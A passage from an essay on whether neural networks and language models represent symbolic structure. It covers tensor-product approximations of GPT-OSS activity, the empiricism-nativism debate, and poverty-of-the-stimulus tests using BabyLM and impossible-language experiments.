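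A high flip rate is weaker evidence of symbols than the three kinds of head in Llama3-70B, because with only two patterns a network could pass the test using a single internal switch between ABA and ABB, as long as the switch did not depend on the words. The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. They kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate subspaces. Depending on the pattern, they then rotated those subspaces or left them alone, so that the right word ended up where the output layer reads. This looks more like Smolensky's way of swapping two nouns by arithmetic on the whole grid than like fetching a value from memory. Two transformers can evidently complete the same pattern in different ways, and it is still unknown how the network without attention does it.

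### Replacing a network's activity with an equation

McCoy and colleagues tried to describe everything a network represents, rather than search for particular heads. They tested whether a sum of role-filler products, of the kind Smolensky proposed, could replace the network's own activity. They first proposed a set of roles, such as subject, verb and object. A training procedure then found a pattern for each filler and each role, along with one fixed transformation that could stretch and rotate the sum, to match the network's activity as closely as possible. Finally, they replaced that activity with the transformed sum and counted how often the network still gave the right answer.

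They first studied small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, networks running on the equation averaged more than 99 per cent correct in eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, and 97.3 per cent in the twelfth.

In the seven language models, which included versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the researchers used the equation to approximate the activity at the full stop after a sentence. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that activity. Given the equation's output instead, this network reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", correctly. With more complicated sentences, roles based on word position worked much better than grammatical roles, so the activity at the full stop seems to encode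 mainly word order. Because a separate network reconstructed the sentences, these results don't show that the language models themselves use the information in that activity.

McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced the activity of one of the models, GPT-OSS, with the equation's output at all 25 layers, for every token that varied from problem to problem. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short computer programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence, such as making it passive. Without the replacement, GPT-OSS got 76 per cent of the syllogisms right and at least 94 per cent of the problems in each other task. With it, average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, with the largest drop in arithmetic. The best roles were specific to the task, and each token's activity had to include information about earlier tokens as well as the token itself.

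If a representation is a sum, a researcher can edit it by subtracting one term and adding another. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. Subtracting "3" in its role and adding "8" in the same role should change the answer to −34, and edits of this type worked 98 per cent of the time. An edit can also keep the filler and change the role. The edit mentioned earlier made "clever" describe the lawyer instead of the doctor by subtracting "clever" as a description of the subject and adding it as a description of the object. In a task where GPT-OSS put sentences into the present tense, edits that moved an adjective between subject and object worked 98 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for relative clauses and 89 per cent for prepositional phrases.

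Editing the activity at a word's own position was usually enough to change the word. Moving a word to another role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the activity at later words, so information about structure is spread across more positions than information about which words are present.

### Could the equation fit anything?

An equation with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data, so McCoy and colleagues needed to show that theirs could fail to fit. Once they have chosen the roles, the equation is quite restrictive. For example, if the roles are positions counted from the left, the pattern for the list QMZ, minus the pattern for QS, plus the pattern for VS, must equal the pattern for VMZ, a constraint that a neural network could violate.

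The equation did fail when the roles were wrong. Giving every letter the same role, which discards their order, worked poorly for networks that copied or reversed lists, but fairly well for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. More roles did not guarantee a better fit. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its neighbours had 729 roles, but for networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists it always did worse than counting from both ends, which needed only 21. The comparison is less conclusive for GPT-OSS, because in five of the six tasks the best scheme also had the most roles.

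A more serious worry is that a network might have a separate, unrelated pattern for each pair, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. The equation could then fit perfectly by matching each pattern separately, even if the network had no reusable parts. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when they fitted the equation. For instance, they might leave out C in third place but include C in other places and other letters in third place. They then used the equation to predict the network's activity for lists with C third.

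If the network's patterns for pairs were unrelated, the equation would have no basis for this prediction. At best, one could place the familiar letters and guess where the others go. With three letters left to place, that guess would be right one time in six. The equation did much better than that for every network except GPT-OSS on arithmetic and the small transformer that interleaved letters. McCoy and colleagues also tried the method on a network they had built with an unrelated pattern for every pair. The equation worked for the pairs used to fit it and failed completely on the rest, so the test can detect a network without reusable parts.

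The test shows that the network represents familiar combinations systematically, but not whether it can handle new ones, a question that matters for the argument of 1988. McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs from the equation, but the network had been trained on all of them. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic representations only for the combinations in its training data.

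### Implementation or something less exact

Classicists already had an interpretation of results like these. Wu and colleagues attribute to Marcus the prediction that a network that behaved systematically would merely be implementing a classical architecture with variable binding. Yang and colleagues write that their findings can be seen as "a vindication of longstanding claims" that human cognition needs some form of symbol processing, innate or learned. Millière, who worked on the variable-binding study, has instead interpreted similar findings as evidence of graded, non-classical binding. McCoy and colleagues hold that networks have implicit symbolic structure but realise it only approximately.

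On all three interpretations, these networks have parts that fill roles, and the parts affect what the networks do. The interpretations differ on how much it matters that the parts are inexact. Several measurements bear on this question, but they do not all support the same answer.

It is unclear how exact these representations are. The labels in Llama3-70B carry some information about word identity, and McCoy and colleagues found a similar mixture in GPT-OSS. They compared pairs of edits that moved an adjective between the same two places in the word order but between different grammatical roles. In "the dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", the edit moves "popular" from a phrase about the subject to the object. In "the dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", it moves "popular" from the object to a phrase about the object. Both edits move the adjective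 from fifth word to eighth. If GPT-OSS represented only grammatical roles, and represented them exactly, using one sentence's edit on the other should never work. With phrases like these, it worked at most 7 per cent of the time. With relative clauses, it worked up to 61 per cent of the time, while the correct edit nearly always worked. Grammatical role and word order seem to be partly blended, though some of the overlap may come from flaws in the fitted equation.

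A classicist can reply that a computer's voltages are inexact too, and that only their effects matter. When it comes to effects, the evidence from GPT-OSS favours the classicist. The equation is perfectly regular, so substituting it for the model's activity removes any irregularities, and doing so barely changed the model's accuracy on the six tasks. When McCoy and colleagues made the same substitution at the full stop after complicated sentences, the reader did better than it had with the real activity. In these cases the irregularities look like noise. But a short conventional program could perform all six tasks perfectly, and irregularities are least likely to be useful on tasks like that. McCoy and colleagues expect them to matter more in ordinary language, where grammar must be combined with knowledge of what is likely, but they leave that for later work.

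A classical rule should also apply to any filler, however strange. By this standard, Llama3-70B's 95 per cent accuracy on random words is impressive. A graded account predicts that the remaining errors will be concentrated among unusual words. Yang and colleagues' analysis of the heads cannot test this prediction, because it covered only prompts that the model had answered correctly. The clearest failures are in Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies and fixed roles, and in the networks whose training data contained "hedgehog" only as a subject. Neither is good evidence about a large model trained on most words in many roles.

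The symbolic description accounts for a high share of the model's behaviour, but that share is easy to overstate. McCoy and colleagues counted correct answers, not agreement with the original model. GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of syllogisms wrong, and with the equation substituted in, it could be equally accurate but make mistakes on different problems. The equation also replaces only the model's representation of the problem, while the model's own weights still do all the processing. A classical theory requires rule-governed operations as well as structured representations. The best evidence about operations comes from the two studies that traced attention heads, and one of those found a shortcut alongside the rule.

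So far, the findings count strongly against the view that symbolic descriptions have no systematic relation to what these networks do. They fit approximation somewhat better than exact implementation, but none of the experiments is decisive, because the interventions replaced one value of a variable completely with another. In a more telling test, similar to setting a carry to half strength in the networks that add, researchers would set the activity partway between "8" and "5", or between A and B. They would then check whether later layers settled on one value, as exact implementation requires, or whether the intermediate value influenced the answer.

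None of these experiments measured anything in a brain. McCoy and colleagues see some reason for optimism, because the equation fits language models and language models predict recordings of brain activity fairly well. But the equation may still not fit brain activity. Two measures that each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third can be uncorrelated with each other, and the part of a model's activity that resembles the brain's may not be the part that the equation captures. McCoy and colleagues say that strong claims about the brain would require looking for such structure in brain recordings.

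The most direct link to people at present comes from research on spelling. In a 2010 study cited by McCoy and colleagues, Fischer-Baum and co-workers studied people with acquired writing disorders and concluded that people represent a letter's position by counting from both ends of the word. The same role scheme worked best for the small networks. This agreement shows that psychologists can test on people the kind of role scheme that researchers find in networks. It doesn't show that people use tensor products, since a symbolic memory could label positions the same way.

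## Whether general-purpose learning can replace innate knowledge

Llama3-70B developed its symbol abstraction heads during training, without anyone programming them, through the same repeated correction of errors that teaches other networks to classify photographs. If one general method of learning can produce such structure, perhaps children acquire the structure of human thought in a similar way, without innate knowledge of particular subjects. Empiricists think so because they believe nearly all knowledge comes from experience, while nativists think a good deal of it is innate.

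Empiricists and nativists both accept that people learn most of their concepts, and that something innate makes the learning possible. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, therefore follows two nativist philosophers, Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis, in defining the dispute as one about what the innate equipment is like. Empiricists hold that we acquire almost all our concepts through repeated use of a few general-purpose systems. Nativists hold that we also have innate concepts, or learning systems specialised for subjects such as number. Buckner's example of a specialised system responds only to flies and controls only the darting of a tongue, whereas a memory that can store any experience is general-purpose.

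### Learning from errors

The traditional empiricist theory of learning is associationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, its basic form holds that experience links pairs of thoughts, so that one tends to bring the other to mind. David Hume thought such links form between thoughts of things that resemble each other, occur close together, or are cause and effect. Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the sound of a bell that had regularly accompanied food. Edward Thorndike's cats learned from the consequences of their actions, repeating the movement that had let them out of a box.

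Animals do not always learn to associate two things that occur together. In experiments published in 1969, Leon Kamin taught rats that a light predicted a shock, then added a sound to the light. The sound now accompanied every shock, but the rats did not learn to expect a shock when they heard the sound alone. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn only when their predictions are wrong. On their account, the rats learned nothing about the sound because the light already led them to expect the shock.

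A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Each signal has a weight, which starts at 0. The rat's prediction is the sum of the weights of the signals present, and a shock counts as 1. After each trial, the weight of every signal present changes by half the error:

new weight = old weight + 0.5 × (outcome − prediction)

| Trial | Signals | Prediction | Error | New weight of light | New weight of sound |
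|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Light | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | Light | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4 | Light and sound | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |

After the fourth trial the two weights add up to exactly 1, so the next prediction is right and learning stops, leaving the sound's weight close to zero. If both signals had been present from the start, each weight would have reached 0.5 after one trial.

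Neural networks learn in much the same way. If the loss is half the square of the error, adjusting a weight to reduce the loss means changing it in proportion to the error, as the rule does. Rothschild quotes Rescorla calling the two rules "virtually identical". Backpropagation extends the method to hidden layers.

### One method for words, pictures and games

Rothschild argues that deep learning supports a modest form of associationism, because networks have learned very different tasks by this one gradual method. He attributes this success as much to researchers' work as to the faster computers and additional data that people usually credit. The researchers recast each task so that the error in every guess could be measured from the data.

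This is simple with text, because the next word is the correct answer. Generating pictures took more ingenuity. A program adds random noise to a photograph, and the network has to predict the noise that was added, so that noise serves as the correct answer. After training, the network can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture emerges.

Games are harder still, because a chess program may get no feedback until the game ends, and the result doesn't show which move caused a loss. In temporal-difference learning, the network estimates its chance of winning from each position and adjusts its earlier estimates to match its later ones. If it estimates 50 per cent before a move and 70 per cent afterwards, the first estimate was apparently too low, and the network adjusts its weights to raise it. Once the estimates are good, the program can choose moves that lead to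 positions with a high chance of winning.

Rothschild grants that one can describe almost any kind of learning as correcting errors, but he is impressed that networks can actually learn tasks framed this way. There are exceptions, since he says that networks trained on observations of moving objects still do not recover Newton's laws. But the successes undermine an old argument for nativism, which held that much of our knowledge must be innate because no method of learning is powerful enough to produce it.

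Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, objected in 2025 that "supervised learning", which uses examples labelled with correct answers, "is not something that happens in nature." Rothschild agrees that nature supplies no labels, but thinks that animals can get the equivalent from experience. An animal that predicts what it will see next finds out a moment later whether it was right. There is also evidence that dopamine signals in the brain track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as temporal-difference learning requires, although this interpretation remains disputed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rothschild's answer shows that animals have a source of correction, but not that they use it as networks do, and he acknowledges that the learning algorithms of current AI have no known biological implementation.

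Rothschild's associationism is narrower than the traditional kind. A pure associationist holds that thinking, as well as learning, consists of links between ideas. But a link between "green" and "toucan" only makes one idea follow the other, which is different from thinking that a toucan is green. Rothschild holds that slow, associative training can produce a system whose reasoning is "not itself associationist", and he does not claim that a trained language model thinks by association.

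The training also depends on architecture that associationists never imagined. A convolutional network has to process every small area of a picture in the same way, and Rothschild says that networks can feasibly learn to recognise objects only with such a constraint. Transformers depend on attention. Error correction therefore explains how the weights change, but not why a particular design can learn a particular task.

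### Built-in faculties without built-in ideas

Buckner thinks empiricists can accept this architecture as innate. When John Locke compared the mind at birth to a blank slate, he meant that it contained no ideas, but he assumed that people are born able to remember, compare and combine ideas. Buckner defends a moderate empiricism of this kind. On his view, the mind starts with general faculties such as perception, memory, imagination and attention, and these derive all its concepts from experience. He pairs each faculty with networks that do part of its work:

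| Faculty | Network | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Deep convolutional network | Recognises objects despite changes in position and angle |
| Memory | Episodic controller | Stores past situations and uses similar ones to choose an action |
| Imagination | Generative adversarial network or variational autoencoder | Produces new examples of a type, such as a picture of a cat |
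| Attention | Transformer | Gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter for the current step |

Buckner finds only early attempts at empathy and other social abilities. No existing system combines all the faculties, and he expects coordinating them to be a separate problem.

The case is strongest for perception, because the design of convolutional networks came from research on the brain. In Brain Inspired's *BI 142 Cameron Buckner* (2022), Buckner describes two types of cell in the visual system. Simple cells respond to a feature, such as an edge, at one place and angle. Complex cells take input from several simple cells that detect the same feature at slightly different places or angles, and respond if any one of them is active enough. An edge can therefore move a little without changing the complex cell's response. Convolutional networks stack many pairs of layers that work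 like this, and each pair makes recognition less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

Buckner claims only that deep neural networks partly model imagination. Hume held that the mind can combine the ideas of a horse and a horn to imagine a unicorn, but he saw no hope of explaining how. Fodor and Pylyshyn accused Hume of cheating, arguing that an associationist could not justifiably assume such a faculty. Buckner replies that Hume never said faculties had to be learned, and that networks that produce novel pictures now offer a mechanism Hume lacked.

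*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a critic's commentary on the book, objects that this mechanism solves a different problem from the one Fodor raised. Fodor wanted to know why someone who has often met bells and food together thinks of food on hearing a bell. A generative network goes from the general idea of a bell to a picture of a particular bell, which does not explain how past pairings affect present thoughts. The objection is fair, but an empiricist can answer Fodor another way. In the example of the light and the shock, past pairings affect the present prediction because they changed a weight, without any faculty of imagination.

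The commentary also cites evidence that networks combined ideas badly. In one study, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, got single descriptions such as "red cube" right more than 92 per cent of the time, but got no new combinations right when word order mattered, as in "cube behind cylinder". These results date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current systems. Regardless of how those systems perform, a developer who improves a network by choosing special training data may no longer be modelling human learning, because children don't get such data.

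### How much of the architecture is knowledge

Nativists can reply that built-in architecture is innate structure under another name. Gary Marcus expresses the dispute as a formula:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for algorithms, *r* for formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. Marcus takes empiricists to set *r* and *k* to zero and *a* to almost nothing. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, he pointed out that these networks are built on the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears. LeCun and his colleagues had described this in 1989 as "a priori knowledge of the task".

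Buckner answers that no important empiricist has held the view in Marcus's formula. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* point out, some innate structure is unavoidable, because learning could never begin if every mental process had to be learned. Buckner is concerned with how widely a built-in assumption applies. The assumption built into convolutional networks also helps with non-spatial data, and it is far weaker than the whole of Euclidean geometry, which Descartes and Leibniz thought innate. He makes some concessions about AlphaZero, a program whose developers said it had learned the board game Go from a blank slate. He accepts its built-in procedure for exploring possible moves as general, because it would be useful for many problems, but he finds it "more suspect" that the developers had fitted parts of the network to Go.

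This distinction is reasonable but has no sharp boundary. An innate concept of an object or a cause would apply to far more situations than an innate fly detector, but to fewer than a general memory.

The best-known evidence for nativism also concerns objects and causes. Griffiths and colleagues note that babies seem to be biased towards tracking objects and inferring causes, and the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey credit infants with a small set of "core knowledge" that includes concepts of objects, agents and number. Buckner considers the evidence much less settled than nativists in AI suggest. Several well-known results in infant psychology have failed to replicate, and other psychologists explain the same data by general learning. Even expectations that appear early may be learned, since a four-month-old who has been awake for eight hours a day has had nearly a thousand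 hours of experience.

Experiments on rats provide clearer evidence of specialised learning. John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water together with a light and a sound, then made them ill with radiation. The rats associated the illness with the taste but not with the light or sound. When the experimenters used shocks instead of radiation, the rats associated the shocks with the light and sound but not the taste. Pavlov had thought that any stimulus could serve as a signal, and a fully general learner would have treated the two cases alike.

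The rats may still have learned by correcting errors. In the earlier example, every weight changed by half the error. If the fraction were instead a half for taste and illness but close to zero for light and illness, the rats would use the same rule for both, but a built-in preference would determine what they learned easily. Rothschild points out more generally that a shared mechanism is compatible with innate biases about particular subjects, so the success of error correction in AI does not show that people lack such biases.

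### Priors that come from training

Meta-learning complicates the dispute, because it lets general learning produce the kind of bias that nativists attribute to evolution. Griffiths and colleagues describe a network trained on many small problems, each with a few pictures labelled as belonging to a category or not. If the categories always depend on shape, the network should acquire a bias towards shape, and will need very few examples to learn a new category of this kind. Training on categories that depend on colour should produce a colour bias instead. In one version of meta-learning, the training produces starting weights that act as a prior, meaning what a learner assumes before seeing the evidence.

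A nativist can argue that this training corresponds to evolution rather than childhood. A trained network facing a new problem would then be like a newborn that already has useful expectations. If so, a language model that learns a new task from two examples is no evidence that a child could do the same without innate knowledge.

Empiricists reply that people also learn how to learn within a single lifetime, as when someone who has solved many puzzles of one type becomes quick at new ones. They also reply that evolution may be unable to install knowledge in this way. Buckner cites the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who argues that genes are more likely to specify general patterns of wiring than knowledge of particular subjects. If so, evolution could give children something like a convolutional network's design, but not its trained weights.

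### What remains in dispute

Even when both sides accept innate architecture, they disagree about how many innate concepts and specialised learning systems people have, and how specialised those systems are. Fodor once held that nearly all simple concepts are innate, including the concept of a carburettor. Laurence and Margolis suggest specialised systems for nearly thirty subjects, among them disease, kinship and tools, and some linguists add an innate grammar. Spelke and Carey think only a handful of innate concepts are needed, and Buckner thinks none are. He proposes that researchers build some systems with innate concepts and others with only general faculties, and see which become more successful or more like people.

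Such a contest is informative about children only if the systems learn from what children experience. Language models train on vastly more words than a child hears. Video from a camera on a child's head is closer to a child's experience, because it records roughly what one child saw. If a network with no innate concept of an object were trained only on such video and came to expect hidden objects to persist, that would show that the expectation does not require the innate concept. The networks trained on such recordings so far have weak symbolic abilities, but this is only slight evidence for nativism, because they may lack a suitable architecture rather than innate concepts. The recordings also leave out part of the child's experience, because a network trained on them cannot act to see what happens, as a baby does when pushing a cup off a table.

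## What language models show about how children learn language

Nativists have made their most detailed case about grammar. Since the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that children could not learn the grammar of their language from what they hear unless they were born with some knowledge of what grammars are like, which he calls universal grammar. Language models look like a counterexample because they produce grammatical English without being given a grammar, but whether they are one depends on what the argument claims.

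### The poverty of the stimulus

English speakers turn "the dog will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front: "Will the dog bark?" If a sentence has more than one "will", they move the one in the main clause, however many words come before it. A child who had heard only short questions might conclude that the rule is to move the first "will". That rule would turn "the dog that will chase the cat will bark" into "Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?" Moving the last "will" works for this sentence but fails for "the dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark". Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, uses these examples to show that no rule based on counting always finds the right word. The correct rule depends on constituents, the phrases into which a sentence divides.

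Children rarely hear sentences that could show them which rule is right. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1 per cent of speech to children. Parents do not explain the rule either. Yet in a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged about four and a half to six got 80 per cent of questions that depend on the rule right, compared with 38 per cent for younger children.

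The argument from the poverty of the stimulus generalises from cases like this. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is compatible with many of the wrong rules.
3. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule all the same.
4. A general-purpose learner, with no bias specific to language, could not reliably do so from the same input.
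5. Therefore children have innate biases specific to language.

Yang and colleagues word the fourth step more cautiously, saying it is "not obvious" how a general-purpose learner could succeed. But if the claim is only that nobody has worked out how, the conclusion does not follow, because someone still might.

To refute the claim that general-purpose learners must fail, a language model would need to have no built-in bias specific to language, learn from the kind and amount of language that children hear, and reliably arrive at the correct rule. Such a model would provide a how-possibly explanation, showing that children could learn the rule without innate grammar but not that they do.

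A model might succeed using indirect evidence. Even if its training text had no questions containing "that will chase the cat", it would have many sentences in which a phrase of this kind behaves as a unit, for example where "it" could replace the whole phrase. In that text, "chase" would also almost never follow "the dog that", which makes "Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?" improbable. The second clue requires no knowledge of constituents, so a model can prefer the right question without having learned the right rule.

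### Piantadosi's challenge and the reply

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi drew the boldest conclusion from the success of language models, writing in a 2023 preprint that it undermines "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" made by linguists in Chomsky's tradition. The published chapter, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), has the same title, but its summary is milder and refers only to "strong claims". Piantadosi also holds that the models are genuine theories of language, with their own representations of grammar and meaning.

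Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied that Piantadosi had not solved the original puzzle of how children learn so much from so little. They estimated that a child hears at most about ten million words a year. At that rate, hearing a trillion words would take 100,000 years, and developers train large models on several trillion. Piantadosi expected methods of training on small amounts of text to "inevitably improve", but Kodner and colleagues saw no reason for such confidence, because the field had advanced by using more data each year.

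They also denied that the models are blank slates: "Ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias." In a 2020 study they cite, Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a few examples that fitted two rules, one based on hierarchical structure and the other on linear order. Transformers generalised by the hierarchical rule and convolutional networks by the linear one. Nobody had programmed either preference, so it must have come from the networks' designs.

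Finally, Kodner and colleagues appeal to the mathematical theory of learning. No method can learn every rule a computer could follow, from any kind of data, within practical limits of time and data. A learner that succeeds with little data must therefore favour some rules over others. They conclude that the theory "clearly and firmly" supports the poverty of the stimulus argument, and ask what such biases could be if not some form of universal grammar.

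This goes too far, because the theory shows that a learner needs some bias, which empiricists accept, but not that the bias must be specific to language. A limited memory or a preference for simple rules would also favour some grammars over others. If any such bias counts as universal grammar, then everyone believes in universal grammar and Piantadosi has nothing to refute. The objection about data is much stronger, because the argument is about what children can learn from the experience they have.

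### Models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, aims to close the data gap. Competitors train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words from sources such as conversations with children, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. The organisers want to make training cheaper and to learn which conditions let people learn language so efficiently.

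The usual test is BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best entry scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after training on 100 million, and that an individual person scores roughly 90 per cent.

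Most of BLiMP covers ordinary grammar, for which children have plenty of evidence. Yang and colleagues therefore built a test from four phenomena that nativists cite, with 4,500 pairs in all:

- *Questions*: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" but not "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
- *Reflexives*: "The boy said the girl likes herself" but not "The boy said the girl likes himself".
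- *Islands*, phrases from which a question word cannot move: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- *Wanna*: "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The researchers trained models from scratch on 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. By most estimates, a child hears 10 to 50 million words before age five. In the training texts of up to 50 million words, about three-quarters of the material was transcribed speech. For one version of the training text, the researchers removed every sentence that directly showed which rule was correct, to see whether indirect evidence was enough. The 100-million-word text still contained the direct evidence. The table gives the percentage of pairs that transformers got right, and the results for a much simpler program that predicts each word from only the four words before it.

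| | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million | Four-word program, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 43.1 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 61.4 |
| Wanna | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 74.6 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that transformers beat chance on all four phenomena with only 10 million words and no direct evidence. They think this challenges the claim that innate grammar is the only possible way to acquire these rules. The evidence is fairly good for islands and reflexives. With 50 million words, transformers did much better than the four-word program, so they had learned more than which words tend to occur close together.

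On questions, the standard example, the transformers were barely better than chance, and at 50 million words they did slightly worse than a program that cannot represent constituents. Children's scores are not directly comparable, because the children had to produce questions or act out sentences, while the models chose between two sentences. But children's scores on questions rise from 38 to 80 per cent within a few years, whereas the models' scores did not improve with more text.

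Adding the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. With 50 million words, the transformers averaged 69.0 per cent without it and 66.9 per cent with it. The models' shortcomings therefore did not come from seeing too few of the sentences whose rarity nativists emphasise.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving a small transformer biases that might help a child. They trained it first on an artificial language of matching brackets, guided its attention with the grammatical structure of each sentence, or gave it a short memory that gradually lengthened. These changes generally improved scores on broad tests of grammar but had no consistent effect on the four phenomena. Guidance from sentence structure helped with questions and reflexives, while brackets combined with a short memory helped with islands. These structural biases did not produce a childlike learner either, so the failures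 of ordinary transformers are weak evidence for innate grammar.

### How childlike the training is

Bazin and colleagues, writing in September 2026, question whether such models learn under conditions like a child's. Researchers do not agree on what a realistic sample of a child's input would contain. Only about 10 per cent of the text used to train the winning entry in the second BabyLM challenge was speech to children, and the third challenge's winner in the 10-million-word category used none. A child also hears each conversation only once, while models typically go through their training text between three and ten times. Ten passes through 100 million words can amount to a billion words of exposure. The organisers set no limit on the number of passes in the first two challenges, reasoning that people can go on learning from their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object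 that this is a substantial assumption about how children learn, which the organisers did not justify.

The type of text made surprisingly little difference. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on that much Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children and models learn differently, because a model that learned like a child should respond when its input is more like a child's. This inference is shaky, as they partly acknowledge, because children in some societies are rarely spoken to directly and still learn to talk. We don't know that a different mixture of input would harm a child's grammar.

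They conclude that models trained on realistic amounts of text have neither refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument nor shown that innate grammar is necessary. Repeated passes through the training text give models an advantage over children, which makes the models' poor scores on questions more striking. But the models are at a disadvantage too, because a child hears words from people who point, look at things and respond. Poor results from models trained only on text therefore do not show that a general-purpose learner with a child's whole experience would fail.

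Another problem is that probability measures more than grammar. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences about craving "a glass of cold water" with three kinds of odd variant. In eight models, "water cold", which is ungrammatical, was about as improbable as "cold tears", which is merely strange, and "cold laptops" was more improbable than either. Comparing two sentences that differ only in grammar partly avoids this problem. But "When do you wanna laugh?" and "Who do you wanna laugh?" also differ in a word, so a model could prefer the first because "when" goes better with "laugh".

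### Languages that no child could learn

Chomsky has another argument that does not depend on the amount of data. He thinks language models would be uninformative about people even if they learned English perfectly, because they would be equally good at learning a language that no human could acquire. In a 2023 newspaper essay, he and two co-authors wrote that such programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". A theory of human language should explain why languages have the forms they do, and a learner that accepts every form equally cannot explain that.

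"Impossible" here usually means that a language breaks rules linguists believe all human languages follow. For example, no known language has a grammatical rule that requires speakers to count words. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) notes a weaker version of the claim, that people have strong biases against such languages but could perhaps learn them.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by altering the BabyLM text and training a small model, GPT-2, from scratch on each altered version. Some shuffled the words of every sentence, others reversed all or part of it, and others changed how verbs show whether their subject is singular or plural. In ordinary English, "he cleans his very messy bookshelf" has an "-s" on the verb. In the comparison language, a separate marker, S, comes straight after the verb, as in "He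 clean S his very messy bookshelf". In the counting language, the marker comes after the next four words, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

The main measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words among which a model is choosing at each step. Lower is better. The models learned English and the comparison languages faster than the impossible ones, and had most trouble with randomly shuffled sentences. The counting language was only slightly harder by this measure, so Kallini and colleagues looked at the marker itself. They calculated its surprisal,

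*S* = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the marker at the point where it appeared. A marker with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one sixteenth has a surprisal of 4. Surprisal was lowest when the marker followed the verb. The model did learn to expect it four words later, but less well.

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, which means that words that help predict each other tend to be close together. Human languages share this tendency. If they are right, a general-purpose learner can favour natural languages over some unnatural ones without any innate grammar.

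Hunter objects that the experiment did not test what linguists claim. They do not say that people find it hard to relate words that are far apart, since "will" moves a long way in many questions. They say that people readily learn distant relations that depend on constituents but not ones that depend on counting. Kallini and colleagues compared a counting rule with a rule that involves no distance. Hunter proposes a fairer comparison, in which the marker comes after the verb's object:

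| Where the marker goes | With a longer object | With a short object |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the verb | He clean S the bookshelf with glee | He clean S it with a big red broom |
| Four words after the verb | He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean it with a big S red broom |
| After the verb's object | He clean the bookshelf S with glee | He clean it S with a big red broom |

A learner biased only towards closeness would do best with the first rule. A humanlike learner should also find the third easier than the second. But objects are often shorter than four words, and in those cases closeness alone could favour the third rule. Researchers would have to match the distances to find out whether constituents matter.

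### More languages and larger models

The original result may also be peculiar to English. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier for the model in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Difficulty varied much more between languages than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian, for instance, were harder than every impossible version of the other seven languages.

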